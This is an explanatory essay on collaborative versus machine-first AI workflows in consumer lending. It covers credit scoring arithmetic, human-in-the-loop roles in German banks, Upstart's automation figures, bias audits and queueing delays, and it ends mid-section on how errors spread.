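# Human-AI collaboration and fully automated workflows: speed, deliberation and the value of human judgement

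## What separates a collaborative workflow from a machine-first one?

Banks, insurers and benefit offices decide large numbers of similar cases, and many now use artificial intelligence (AI) to make some or all of those decisions. Broadly, either people and software work on every case together, or the software decides by default and people handle the rest. Consumer lending allows a useful comparison because lenders have tried both approaches and eventually learn whether granting a loan was a mistake. For most of the history of consumer credit, a person made the loan decision, according to PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026), and mortgage lenders are now bringing in AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves. Finkelstein (2026), in *Wither AI*, did not expect a fully automated US mortgage soon, because laws and regulators still call for a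 responsible person.

Suppose someone applies for a personal loan of $10,000. Her income is steady and she pays her card bills on time, but a court record shows that a roofing firm sued her two years ago. In a collaborative workflow, software gathers her records, estimates the chance that she won't repay and recommends refusal. A loan officer then reviews the file and calls her. She explains that she withheld the last payment because the new roof leaked, and that she and the firm settled. The officer approves the loan three days after she applied. In a machine-first workflow, the same software compares the same estimate with a cut-off the lender chose in advance and sends her a refusal within a minute. A person looks at her file only if she complains.

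The two workflows differ in the person's role. In a collaborative workflow, which some writers call human-AI symbiosis, a person acts on every case together with an AI system. In a machine-first workflow, the machine decides by default and people handle exceptions, complaints or nothing at all. This distinction doesn't depend on whether the officer is right. The applicant may have invented the leak, and three days may be too long for someone whose car has broken down.

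When all the loan officers go home, applications pile up in a collaborative workflow, while a machine-first one keeps issuing decisions. Baum and Laux (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. They call a person a "gate" if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and a "switch" if the process runs anyway and they can only correct it. A well-known ten-step scale of automation treats this difference as just one more step. At level five the computer acts if the person approves, so an officer who doesn't respond blocks the loan. At level six it acts unless the person vetoes within a set time, so the loan goes through if the officer doesn't respond.

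### Licklider's partnership

The idea of humans and computers collaborating goes back at least to March 1960, when the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider published *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. He took the word "symbiosis" from biology, where it means two unlike organisms living in close association, such as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it.

J. C. R. Licklider knew his evidence was slight. Having found no time-and-motion study of technical thinking, he tracked his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, which included finding information, plotting graphs and teaching an assistant to plot them. When he wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, he found that no two experimenters had defined the speech-to-noise ratio in the same way. He spent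 several hours converting the figures, then saw the answer within seconds. He was also embarrassed to notice how often he had chosen what to work on by whether the clerical part was feasible. His percentage may not apply to anyone else, but a loan officer could plausibly spend an hour assembling payslips and a minute judging the application.

Licklider therefore proposed a division of labour. People would set the goals, ask the questions, form hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle very unlikely situations, which he thought too numerous to neglect. Machines would do the routine work between decisions, such as calculating, plotting, simulating and testing models against data. They would also make "elementary evaluations" of courses of action when the data could support a formal statistical analysis. A lender with records of several hundred thousand past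 loans has that kind of data, so Licklider's division would assign a good part of the credit decision to the machine.

Licklider wrote of working with a computer as with a colleague, but he gave the machine a "clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern-matching. Later writers have sometimes described the partnership as more equal than he did. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, reads him as proposing a co-equal colleague and contrasts him with the engineer Douglas Engelbart, whose 1962 report treated the computer as a tool for extending human intellect. Tong also finds that writers often use "symbiosis" and "augmentation" interchangeably, so readers can't tell from the label alone who makes the decisions.

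A more serious objection to the list is the "MABA-MABA trap" ("men are better at, machines are better at"), which Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn of in *Humans in the Loop*. A policymaker falls into it by adding a person to do what an algorithm does badly and overlooking the new problems that the combination creates. For example, someone who moves from doing a job to supervising it often has a harder task and less practice at it, as Baum and Laux point out, drawing on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the ironies of automation.

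Licklider called the partnership "probably not the ultimate paradigm" and thought machines might eventually outdo the brain in most of its functions. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines alone would do little thinking of military significance before 1980. He reckoned this left five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though "the 15 may be 10 or 500". Practitioners in other industries now describe a similar path. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly all called close human involvement the current default, and many expected to reduce it as they gained confidence in the systems.

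He also described, without enthusiasm, something close to a machine-first workflow. In "semi-automatic" systems, designers had aimed for full automation, and the people who remained did the jobs that the designers had failed to automate. He thought business hardly needed the close partnership, because a company president had time for briefings and conferences. Some businesses have less time, such as a lender that promises an answer in a minute.

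### What "machine-first" means

"Machine-first" has no settled technical meaning. In *The first step in a Machine First transformation*, the IT company TCS uses it as a trademark for automating whatever a business can automate and keeping people for the rest. TCS quotes an analyst who spoke of giving technology the "first right of refusal" on work. Search Engine Journal's *Machine-First Architecture* uses the phrase for websites that software can read and use.

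The term "AI-first" is also used inconsistently. The consultancy BCG applies it to companies in which people define the outcomes and AI agents work out how to achieve them. In research on AI advice, as *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) explains, an "AI-first" workflow shows people the machine's recommendation before they judge, while a "human-first" workflow asks them for a provisional answer beforehand. Both workflows are collaborative in the sense used here because a person makes the decision. "Machine-first" here refers only to who decides when nobody steps in.

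### Five designs

Between an officer with a paper file and a program that nobody checks there are many arrangements. Five are enough to place most lenders.

| Design | Who decides | When a person sees the case | Who can stop a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | The loan officer | From the start | The officer or a superior |
| Person advised by AI | The officer, with the model's recommendation in view | Before every decision | The officer, by withholding approval |
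| AI that passes on hard cases | The model for some cases, an officer for the rest | Before the decision, in referred cases only | The officer in referred cases; nobody in the others |
| AI with later audit or appeal | The model | After the decision, if the applicant appeals or an auditor picks the file | Nobody beforehand; a reviewer may reverse it later |
| AI alone | The model | Never, as an individual case | Nobody in a single case; managers can shut the system down |

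In a collaborative workflow, a person makes the decision with advice from AI. Workflows in which AI decides alone are machine-first, including those that allow for later audit or appeal. In selective automation, AI decides some cases alone and passes the hard ones to people by a stated rule, such as referring every application above $50,000. This design is machine-first where the machine's decision is the default, but an officer who receives a referred file with the model's estimate attached is working collaboratively on that file.

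The phrase "human in the loop" covers more than one category in the table, and writers disagree about what it includes. Baum and Laux use it only for gates. Crootof and colleagues apply it to anyone involved in a particular decision that an algorithm helps to make, whether or not that person is useful there. Here it means a person who can affect an individual automated decision before it takes effect, which includes an officer with a veto but not an auditor who arrives a week later. The order of events matters more than the time of the check. A lender that holds the day's approvals for an evening check before paying out still has a person who can stop each loan, but if it pays at once, the same check can only improve later decisions or help recover money.

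Each position has a different weakness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of every decision as the strongest and slowest control, which turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises. Supervisors who step in only for exceptions save time, but this relies on vigilance, which declines over time. People who review only overall results can cover any number of cases but learn late about harm to individual applicants. The same work recommends layering the three according to the stakes, with individual approval for cases that exceed a certain value or involve vulnerable people.

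Even a workflow described as "AI alone" depends on people to choose the data, build the model and set the cut-off. Crootof and colleagues compare this to a lift, which no longer has an operator but still has a passenger who chooses the floor, so whether a person is in the loop depends on what one counts as part of the loop.

The table above ranks designs on a single scale, by who makes the credit decision, so it doesn't show how much of the other work is automated. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) uses an older division of automated work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying it out. A lender can automate any of these separately. Software might collect every document and transfer the money while an officer makes every choice in between. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist whose work Tong reviews, goes further, rejecting the assumption that more automation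 must mean less human control. His model is something like a digital camera, which automates a great deal but leaves the photographer in charge of the picture.

### The vocabulary of a loan office

Throughput is the number of cases a process completes in a given time. An officer who needs twenty minutes for each file completes 24 in an eight-hour day. Turnaround time is the time from a case's arrival to its decision, including waiting. The applicant with the leaking roof therefore had a turnaround time of three days, even if the officer spent only twenty minutes on her file.

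Deliberation means spending time and effort weighing reasons and evidence before deciding. An officer deliberates while comparing an applicant's account with her bank statements. If the file sits in a tray over the weekend, the decision takes longer but involves no more deliberation.

There are two kinds of information to weigh. Hard information consists of facts that can be recorded as data and checked, such as income or repayment history. Soft information is knowledge that is difficult to record this way, such as the applicant's explanation of the lawsuit. Some soft information can be made hard, but detail is lost. If a lender adds a "dispute settled" box to its form, the box records only a small part of her explanation.

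An override is a human decision that departs from the machine's, as when the officer approved the loan against the software's recommendation. An officer can also override the model by refusing someone it would accept. The number of overrides is not very informative by itself, because a lender whose officers almost never override may have an excellent model, or officers who have stopped reading the files.

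The second possibility is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. For example, if the software attaches another woman's lawsuit to the applicant's record and recommends refusal, an officer with forty files to clear may sign without checking the record. Researchers have not settled how much expertise protects against this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites an experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI, while *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that studies of similar systems disagreed on whether experts show the bias.

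### Four aims that people confuse

Arguments about whether to keep a person in the process often go wrong because the two sides want different things from that person. In lending, accuracy means granting loans to people who will repay and refusing those who will not. Speed is how quickly the lender reaches a decision. Cost is what the lender spends to reach it, and faster decisions can cost more because hiring more officers shortens the queue but raises the wage bill. Fair treatment concerns the applicant, who may want reasons, a chance to answer, and the same standard as everybody else.

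Fairness includes treating people as individuals and treating similar people alike, and these can conflict. The officer treated the applicant as an individual by ringing her about her lawsuit. If the officer did not ring the next applicant with a lawsuit, she treated two similar people differently, which a fixed cut-off would have avoided.

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons regulators might want a person involved, including to correct errors, take over when the system breaks down, give reasons, protect the dignity of those affected, bear responsibility, deliberately slow the pace, or simply keep a job. They stress that several of these have nothing to do with making a system more accurate or efficient. If a trial found that loan officers made worse predictions than the software, that would be a strong argument against having them make predictions, but a much weaker one against having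 them hear complaints. A lender might also keep officers out of respect for its customers, but that alone would give it no reason to expect fewer defaults.

Crootof and colleagues also describe how Michigan's unemployment insurance agency gained speed without accuracy or fair treatment when it used a system called MIDAS to find benefit fraud. The system flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them seldom checked, charged them with fraud and, if they didn't reply, began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit put the error rate at 93 per cent. Where a person had reviewed the case, the rate was 44 per cent, although the reviewed cases may have been easier. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud, even though human review had still left many errors.

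## How does an automated credit decision work, and where do people still act?

The applicant with the leaking roof fills in a form with her name, address, income, rent and the $10,000 she wants to borrow, and allows the lender to look up her records. The lender then has to verify her identity, estimate how likely she is to repay, and decide whether to lend to her and at what interest rate. Software can do all of this, though people may step in at any point.

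The identity check comes first because a thief who applies in someone else's name would be assessed on the victim's credit record, which may be excellent. Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a quarterly report from a US lending platform, describes AI models that verify identity and income, detect fraud and identify "loan stacking", in which a borrower takes out several loans at about the same time, before each lender can see the others' loans.

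The lender then buys data from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of how people have handled their debts. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) describes how German banks do this. The bureau, usually Schufa, supplies a score that reflects factors such as missed payments, credit cards and current loans. The bank adds its own rating, based mainly on the income, spending and past transactions in the customer's account.

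### Turning records into a probability

The lender needs to convert these records into a probability of default, the chance that the borrower will fail to repay. The traditional tool is a scorecard, which adds or subtracts points for each fact about the applicant. Suppose a lender starts everyone at 400 points, adds 60 for a steady income and 80 for paying card bills on time, and subtracts 40 for a recent lawsuit. An applicant with all three scores 500.

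The score means nothing until the lender compares it with past loans. Suppose that among earlier borrowers with 500 points, five repaid for every one who defaulted. Her probability of default is then one in six, or 16.7 per cent. Scorecards commonly have a fixed number of points that doubles the odds of repayment. If that number is 20 here, the odds for a score *s* are:

odds of repayment = 5 × 2^((*s* − 500)/20)

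probability of default = 1/(1 + odds)

Without the lawsuit she would have 540 points, odds of 20 to 1 and a probability of default of 4.8 per cent. The lender calculates the points using logistic regression, a standard statistical method that finds the weights that best fit the outcomes of past loans, and then rescales those weights into convenient numbers.

This scorecard deducts 40 points from everyone with a lawsuit, whether or not they pay their other bills. Its designers could add a separate entry for people with a lawsuit and a clean payment record, but they would have to think of that combination first. A boosted-tree model can find such combinations by itself. It consists of many small decision trees, each of which sorts applicants with a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone sued them recently and, if so, whether they have missed a card payment. The tree then slightly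 raises or lowers the estimated risk for each resulting group. Each new tree is fitted to the errors that remain after the previous ones, and a model often has hundreds of trees.

The model adds the adjustments in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of default. If the starting value is −2.0 and three trees contribute +0.5, −0.3 and +0.1, the total is −1.7. The probability of default is then 1/(1 + e^1.7), or 15.4 per cent.

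Even a good model leaves a lot of uncertainty about individual borrowers. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited a large US online platform that approves and prices personal loans without human intervention. The platform gave them every variable in its risk model but withheld the model's scores, so they trained their own boosted-tree model on the same variables. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, their model would rate the defaulter as riskier about two times in three, compared with one time in two by chance. These borrowers had already passed the platform's screening, though, which probably made them harder to tell apart than applicants in general.

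### The cut-off

A probability of 16.7 per cent doesn't tell the lender what to do. That depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Suppose the lender earns $800 if she repays and loses $5,000 if she defaults, having recovered some of the money by then. If *p* is her probability of default, lending pays on average when:

(1 − *p*) × 800 − *p* × 5,000 > 0

Rearranging gives *p* < 800/5,800, or about 13.8 per cent. When *p* is 10 per cent, the lender expects to make $220 on a loan; when it is 16.7 per cent, the lender expects to lose about $167. The lowest passing score on the scorecard above is 507. The applicant is seven points short, so the software rejects her application.

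The result depends as much on the $800 and the $5,000 as on the model. If better debt collection cut the average loss to $4,000, the break-even point would rise to 16.7 per cent, exactly her estimate. Managers who revise that figure can therefore change the outcome for thousands of applicants without ever seeing their files.

The cut-off is different from the lender's overall default rate. A lender with a cut-off of 13.8 per cent could easily find that only 6 per cent of its borrowers default, because most of them have a risk well below the cut-off. The low average doesn't mean that the lender should relax the cut-off. Coots and colleagues point out that this also makes default rates a poor test of discrimination, because two groups can face the same cut-off and still default at different rates if more members of one group are close to it.

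The cut-off also works only if the probabilities are right. A model could rank every applicant correctly but put all the risks too low, and the lender would then approve too many people. Statisticians call a model calibrated if, for example, about 10 in 100 of the people it gives a 10 per cent risk default. Coots and colleagues' model was well calibrated for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, but it underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. The platform's profits followed the same pattern. It earned 7.7 per cent a year on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3 and 8.8 per cent on loans to the other three groups, and it earned more from women (9.1 per cent) than from men (8.3 per cent). Women were paying too much relative to their actual risk. The platform's model did not use race or gender, and the auditors estimated both from names. Adding those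 estimates to their own model corrected the errors, but US law forbids lenders to do that.

### The price and the notice

A lender can also respond to a higher risk by charging more. If a higher interest rate raised the profit on the applicant's loan from $800 to $1,100, the break-even point would be 1,100/6,100, or 18 per cent, and she would pass. The platform in the audit prices its loans roughly this way. It first estimates the share of the loan it expects to lose, which Coots and colleagues write as:

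(1/*P*₀) × Σ *f*(*t*) × (*P*ₜ − *R*ₜ)

Here *P*₀ is the amount lent, *f*(*t*) is the probability of default in period *t*, *P*ₜ is the amount still owed then and *R*ₜ is the amount the lender expects to recover. Suppose a borrower of $10,000 has a 4 per cent chance of defaulting in the first year with $9,000 outstanding, 3 per cent in the second with $6,000, and 2 per cent in the third with $2,000. If the lender expects to recover nothing, its expected losses are $360, $180 and $40, which total 5.8 per cent of the loan. The total chance of default is 9 per cent, but later defaults cost the lender less because the borrower has already repaid much of the debt. The platform then uses a curve that rises with the expected loss to find a target return, and sets an interest rate to achieve it.

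Charging more has limits because higher payments are harder to keep up and people with good prospects can go elsewhere. Safer borrowers often turn down an offer or shop around, as Coots and colleagues note, which leaves the lender with a riskier group than it approved. The forecasts behind the price can also be wrong. Upstart expects the personal loans it made from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2024, and in the last quarter of 2024, to return less than it originally targeted.

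Finally, the lender tells the applicant its decision. US law gives applicants who are refused the right to know the main reasons. With a scorecard these are fairly easy to find, because the lender can see which entries took the most points off her score. In this case the notice would mention the lawsuit. If the model uses hundreds of decision trees, the lender needs a further calculation to estimate how much each fact contributed. Either way, the notice would explain her score but not what happened with the roof. In Germany, the banking experts whom Züger and colleagues interviewed thought consumers knew too little about which criteria mattered in general and which had decided their own case.

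### The people a lender never learns about

A lender's accounts show the loss when a borrower defaults, but its records don't show when it has refused someone who would have repaid, because that person borrows elsewhere or goes without. The lender can therefore be much too cautious for years without noticing.

Outside researchers also cannot observe whether refused applicants would have repaid. Coots and colleagues had repayment records for 79,251 loans that the platform made in 2019, and data on 125,345 later applications, including refusals. Because of this gap, they tested whether the platform's prices were fair, but not whether its approvals were. As they acknowledge, a lender could turn away minority applicants at random, offer fair terms to the rest, and pass their test.

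Missing outcomes can also mislead the model. Suppose that, before automation, officers called every applicant with a lawsuit and approved only those who had settled, nearly all of whom repaid. The lender then trains a model on these loans, but its database has no field for settlements. The model will treat lawsuits as harmless, and the lender will start to approve people whom its officers would have turned down for good reason. If the officers had refused everyone with a lawsuit, the model would have had no repayment data on such applicants.

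Lenders have several partial remedies. They can assume that rejected applicants would have behaved like similar people whom they accepted, a technique called reject inference, but they don't know whether the two groups are really similar. They can buy bureau data on how rejected applicants handled loans from other lenders, but this covers only applicants who got a loan elsewhere. The most informative method is to approve a random sample of people below the cut-off and see whether they repay. However, with the figures above, the lender would expect to lose $360 on each applicant with a 20 per cent risk, or $360,000 on a thousand of them.

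Upstart makes some loans to gather information. On 30 June 2026, 51 per cent of the loans on its own balance sheet were held for research and development, which includes testing its models on newer products and finding the right prices. A lender has to make some loans to find out how they turn out. That is also the reason for lending to a random sample of people who would otherwise be refused, though Upstart's research loans are not such a sample.

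### Green, yellow and red in German banks

Züger and colleagues studied where people act in practice in German consumer lending, for loans of up to about €1 million. After reviewing published material, they held a roundtable with 13 experts from banks, credit bureaus, research and consumer groups. They then conducted 13 interviews with 19 experts, ten of whom worked for lenders. The others included debt counsellors and staff from Schufa and the financial regulator BaFin. The study is good evidence of how insiders understand the process, but it can't show whether the banks' decisions were right, because the researchers did not collect loan outcomes.

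The banks' software shows its recommendation as a traffic light. Green means front-desk staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should reject it. Yellow means the software has no clear recommendation, so the front desk passes the application to a risk analyst, who considers further criteria and can decide largely independently of the software.

According to the interviewees, this software applies if-then rules based on decisions by the bank's management and doesn't use machine learning. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary by HIIG, the Berlin research institute where most of the team works, describes such rules as the norm in credit assessment and more adaptive AI as still uncommon. The German findings therefore concern people working with fairly simple software and may not apply to lenders that use boosted trees.

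Some staff who used the system every day called it AI, while managers explained that it was not. This confusion matters because an adviser who believes the software has learned from thousands of similar customers may defer to a red light that comes from a rule written without such customers in mind.

One credit-risk expert insisted that "people make the decisions" whatever the rating, citing an analyst who approves a loan despite a poor rating. That seems to be true of analysts but is less clearly true of front-desk staff. According to HIIG, front-desk staff have no authority to decide when the data are clear and make decisions only in exceptional cases. An applicant with a green or red light may therefore sit across from a person and still receive an automated decision, so the traffic light resembles selective automation in this respect.

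### Customers who did not fit the form

The exceptional cases include people whose circumstances did not fit the forms. One adviser described a couple in which the man had accepted a severance payment shortly before retirement. The payment was easily enough to cover the exactly ten months until his pension started, but the rating system had no way to record this and counted him as having no income. In another case, parents on parental leave wanted a home loan. The adviser would not have thought it possible, but a colleague found their situation understandable and said to process everything manually. A third expert complained that online applications have no free-text field, so customers have nowhere to explain a situation that the listed fields don't cover.

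Züger and colleagues take these cases as evidence that human judgement remains indispensable. The cases do show that someone needed to notice the problem, but the start date of a pension and the size of a severance payment are hard information, which the customer can prove with two letters. If the bank added two fields to its form and a rule to compare them, the software could handle the next such couple by itself. The parents' future income might be just as easy to document. People would still be needed for situations too rare or too varied for anyone to have added a field. The interviews don't show how common those situations are, or whether the customers in these cases repaid.

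Employees' freedom to depart from the system can also hurt customers. A business adviser described a customer whose finances looked fine to him, but someone in the credit department objected that the bank didn't lend to that sector because it had once had a default there. The adviser said a machine uses only the figures, which could be an advantage or a disadvantage. He told this as a typical story, not a documented case, and the bank could never have learned whether the customer would have repaid. A financial researcher reported that some banks turn down applications that look good in every respect because an employee has a bad gut feeling, more often for property loans than for consumer loans. Automation doesn't necessarily remove such prejudices, because if the manager who writes the rules shares the objection to a sector, the software will refuse every customer in it.

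How staff use their freedom depends partly on the bank. Züger and colleagues suggest that employees may take more risks if their bonus depends on loan volume rather than accurate forecasts. Those who fear serious consequences for a single mistake may be less willing to depart from the recommendation. If an adviser approves the couple with the severance payment and they default, the adviser may be held personally responsible, whereas nobody will blame an adviser for following a red light.

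### What the people are there for

Crootof and colleagues give nine reasons for involving a person, each corresponding to a role, and one person can have several roles. Züger and colleagues propose adding a role for handling special cases, such as the couple with the severance payment. They also propose widening the resilience role, which originally covered taking over when a system fails, to include yellow lights, where the software is working as intended when it passes a case it can't settle to a person.

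| Role | What the person is there to do | Example in a loan office |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Put right errors, bias or a poor fit with the situation | An officer notices that the lawsuit concerns another woman |
| Resilience | Take over when the system fails | Staff decide by hand during an outage |
| Resilience, as widened by Züger and colleagues | Also take cases that a working system passes on | An analyst decides after a yellow light |
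| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | An officer explains a refusal |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of those affected | An officer hears the applicant before refusing her |
| Accountability | Bear responsibility | A named manager answers for a bad loan |
| Stand-in | Represent human values, or show that someone has attended to them | An officer signs so that the bank can point to human involvement |
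| Friction | Slow the process down | A large loan needs a second signature |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job | A bank retains its branch staff |
| Interface | Help people to use the system | An adviser helps a customer with the form |
| Special case handling, added by Züger and colleagues | Recognise a case that the system can't represent and treat it differently | An adviser processes a severance case manually |

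In the German banks, front-desk staff mainly have the interface and corrective roles, and risk analysts the resilience role. The interface role matters because interviewees often named mistakes on the form as a reason why applications fail. Customers who apply online have to take on this role themselves. Züger and colleagues warn that, with further automation, the applicant could become the only person left in the process, and therefore responsible for knowing how to describe unusual circumstances on the form.

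### How many loans nobody touches

In the second quarter of 2026, 91 per cent of the about 558,000 loans on Upstart's platform were "fully automated", down from 92 per cent a year earlier. Staff were still involved in the other roughly 50,000. Upstart also spent $52.6 million that quarter on verifying borrowers and servicing loans, including the pay of the staff who do this work.

The 91 per cent is a share of the loans that Upstart's platform produced, not of all applicants, so it leaves out everyone who was refused or who turned down an offer. They are the majority, since only 19.7 per cent of genuine requests for a rate led to a loan in the same quarter. We can't tell from this figure whether a person looked at any of the other requests, including those from people like the applicant with the lawsuit.

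It also counts only human involvement by Upstart itself. Its partner banks are the official lenders, although Pape (2026) reports in *Who loses when Upstart becomes its own lender?* that the company plans to make its own national bank the main lender. For personal loans, "fully automated" covers everything from the first request until the money is paid out. For car loans and credit lines secured on a home, it covers only the steps up to approval, because some places require a person to act before the money is paid out.

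The share has barely moved in a year. It was also 91 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*. Upstart warns that the share may fluctuate as the company expands its range of loans, because it depends partly on the mix of products.

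## What does a human step cost in time, and what does leaving it out risk?

Involving a person in processing a loan application slows it down, usually by much more than the time that person spends on it, because applications arrive unevenly and have to wait their turn. Leaving the person out removes the wait, but also removes someone who might have noticed a mistake before the process repeated it thousands of times.

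### How a half-hour review can take ten hours

Suppose a lender has one loan officer, who spends half an hour on an average file, enough for a short interview with the applicant. She can complete two reviews an hour. If applications arrive at random, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average turnaround time in hours:

mean turnaround time = 1/(2 − arrivals per hour)

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the officer is busy | Mean turnaround time | Average number of unfinished files |
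|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 1 hour | 1 |
| 1.6 | 80% | 2.5 hours | 4 |
| 1.8 | 90% | 5 hours | 9 |
| 1.9 | 95% | 10 hours | 19 |
| 1.95 | 97.5% | 20 hours | 39 |

The review itself takes half an hour in every row, and the rest is waiting. When arrivals rise from 1.6 to 1.9 an hour, the officer has only 19 per cent more work, but turnaround time quadruples. This happens because she can't review applications before they arrive, so an idle morning doesn't help her when five come in at two o'clock. At 1.6 arrivals an hour she has enough slack to catch up fairly soon, but at 1.9 she has only three spare minutes in an average hour, so the backlog from one busy afternoon can last for days.

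The formula assumes that applicants apply independently at a steady average rate, that one officer takes the files in order, and that nobody gives up. It also assumes that review times vary a lot, with many short ones and a few very long ones. If every review took exactly thirty minutes, the turnaround time at 1.9 arrivals an hour would be 5.25 hours instead of ten. These are working hours, so a ten-hour turnaround means an answer the next day at the earliest. At two or more arrivals an hour, the formula no longer applies because the backlog keeps growing. Real loan offices don't fit these assumptions exactly, but their delays still rise steeply as staff approach full capacity.

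A second officer working from the same queue would cut the average turnaround at 1.9 arrivals an hour from ten hours to 39 minutes. Each officer would then be busy less than half the time, which looks wasteful to a manager who has to justify the wage bill. Combining offices is cheaper because it needs no extra staff. Two branches with one officer and 1.9 arrivals an hour each have a ten-hour turnaround, but if they share one queue, the turnaround falls to just over five hours.

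Shortening the review helps even more. If software assembled the payslips and cut the average review from 30 minutes to 25, the single officer could complete 2.4 files an hour. With 1.9 files arriving an hour, average turnaround would fall by eight hours, to two. A collaborative workflow can therefore become much faster without removing the person. Sending her fewer files, as in selective automation, also shortens the queue.

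Batching usually lengthens the wait for human review. If a lender reviews all its files at the end of an eight-hour day, the average applicant waits four hours before anyone opens her file. Batching is worthwhile only if handling similar files together speeds up the officer enough to justify the delay, or if the lender needs to compare applicants.

A backlog can last much longer than the peak in demand that caused it. If three applications an hour arrive for one eight-hour day, the officer ends the day with about eight more files than usual. When arrivals return to 1.6 an hour, she can clear only 0.4 extra files an hour, so the backlog takes another twenty working hours to clear. The same arithmetic applies to software, but a lender can rent more computing power for a busy afternoon and can't hire and train another officer that quickly.

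### What happened when mortgage lenders automated

In *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending*, Fuster, Plosser and colleagues (2018) studied nearly all US mortgages from 2010 to mid-2016. They started applications with 135 large non-bank lenders and classed a lender as "fintech" if they could get a preliminary approval online without talking to a loan officer. Fintech lenders took about ten days, or 20 per cent, less than others to get from application to closing. The gap was 7.5 to 9.4 days for home purchases and 9.3 to 14.6 days for refinancing, in which a borrower replaces an existing mortgage with a new one. Purchases always required someone local to value the property, which probably left less to automate.

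The gap tended to grow when the researchers allowed for differences between borrowers, loans and neighbourhoods. Fintech lenders also gained the most business in places where other lenders had been slow. Both findings suggest that online lenders aren't faster just because they attract organised customers who send in their paperwork promptly.

The faster lenders had lower default rates on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a risky part of the market that mainly serves people on lower incomes. Fintech borrowers were about 25 per cent less likely to fall at least 90 days behind than similar borrowers elsewhere. Fuster and colleagues think automated checks against original records may catch fraud that busy staff miss. Fintech lenders may also have been choosier. Their refusal rate seems to have been 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points higher than that of other lenders, although the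 evidence for the difference was weak. Nobody knows how many of those extra refusals went to people with good prospects but unusual finances.

These lenders still employed underwriters, who assess the risk of a loan, but put them in central offices and automated much of the collecting and checking of documents. They were therefore not machine-first in the sense used here, and their ten-day lead is better evidence for organising human work well than for doing without it. Central offices probably helped for the same reason that combining the two branches did.

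Fintech lenders also coped better with peaks in applications. When the number of applications nationwide doubled, they took 7.5 days longer, while other lenders took 13.5 days longer. Fintech lenders' refusal rate fell at such times, so they didn't keep up by turning more people away. Both increases are much smaller than the formula for a single officer predicts, probably because lenders can hire staff or pay overtime, and because a mortgage spends much of its fifty days waiting for things other than an underwriter.

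When interest rates fell to record lows during the pandemic, Americans rushed to refinance. By then 91 per cent of lenders took applications online, but Fuster, Hizmo and colleagues (2021) found in *How Resilient Is Mortgage Credit Supply?* that at the peak, in the summer of 2020, a mortgage took 11 to 13 days longer than the roughly 48 days it had taken before. Lenders tried to hire, and in the third quarter they advertised more than two and a half times as many loan officer jobs as a year earlier. But a new loan officer needed a licence, which involved an exam and fingerprints, and half of the fingerprinting sites had closed early in the pandemic. By October the authorities had issued about 11,200 fewer licences than the researchers would have expected from the number of applications.

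Being a fintech lender didn't help much. An online form saves little time if the application then has to wait for a licensed person. Just before the pandemic, fintech lenders were still six or seven days faster than other non-banks, but their lead had been shrinking by about half a day a year as rivals went online, and it shrank by up to two more days in the boom. The 2021 version of *How Resilient Is Mortgage Credit Supply?* took fintech lenders' growing market share as a sign that technology eased the shortage of capacity. When the 2024 revision compares fintech lenders only with other non-banks and adjusts for the type of loan, that growth almost disappears.

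The data end in 2021, before mortgage lenders began using AI agents, so the ten-day lead and the pandemic delays may not apply to lenders in 2026. Agents may have removed some bottlenecks. But where a licensed person must still act on each loan, that person's time limits how many loans the lender can complete.

### Who pays for the wait

Applicants feel the delay first. Someone buying a house may lose it to another buyer, and someone who needs a car repaired may miss work. In the second half of 2020, mortgage borrowers were 30 to 50 per cent more likely than before the pandemic to report a problem such as a postponed closing or documents that weren't ready.

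Borrowers also paid higher rates than they otherwise would have, because lenders with more applications than they could handle had little reason to pass on the full fall in interest rates. Lenders' gross profit on selling a new mortgage to investors roughly doubled, from about 2.5 per cent of the loan to just over 5 per cent at its peak. The later paper estimates that the industry made $171 billion in gross profit on these sales in the last three quarters of 2020, compared with the $88 billion the same loans would have brought in at the old margin. Fuster and colleagues tested other explanations, such as a greater risk of default, and attribute the increase to limited capacity, which the pandemic made worse.

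Loan officers' workloads also grew, from 5.3 completed loans per officer a month in early 2020 to more than eight, although their pay rose too.

A lender that is slower than its rivals loses customers to them, so it has a good reason to shorten its queue. When every lender is full, customers can't find a faster one, and the industry can profit from the shortage. A lender's accounts are therefore a poor guide to how much its delays harm other people.

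### How quickly a mistake spreads

A machine-first workflow avoids the queue for a person, but its speed also applies to its mistakes. Suppose a lender's software makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 1 per cent of them wrong for the same reason, such as attaching a lawsuit to everyone who shares a name with the defendant. If somebody discovers this after 30 days, the lender has made:

10,000 × 0.01 × 30 = 3,000 wrong decisions

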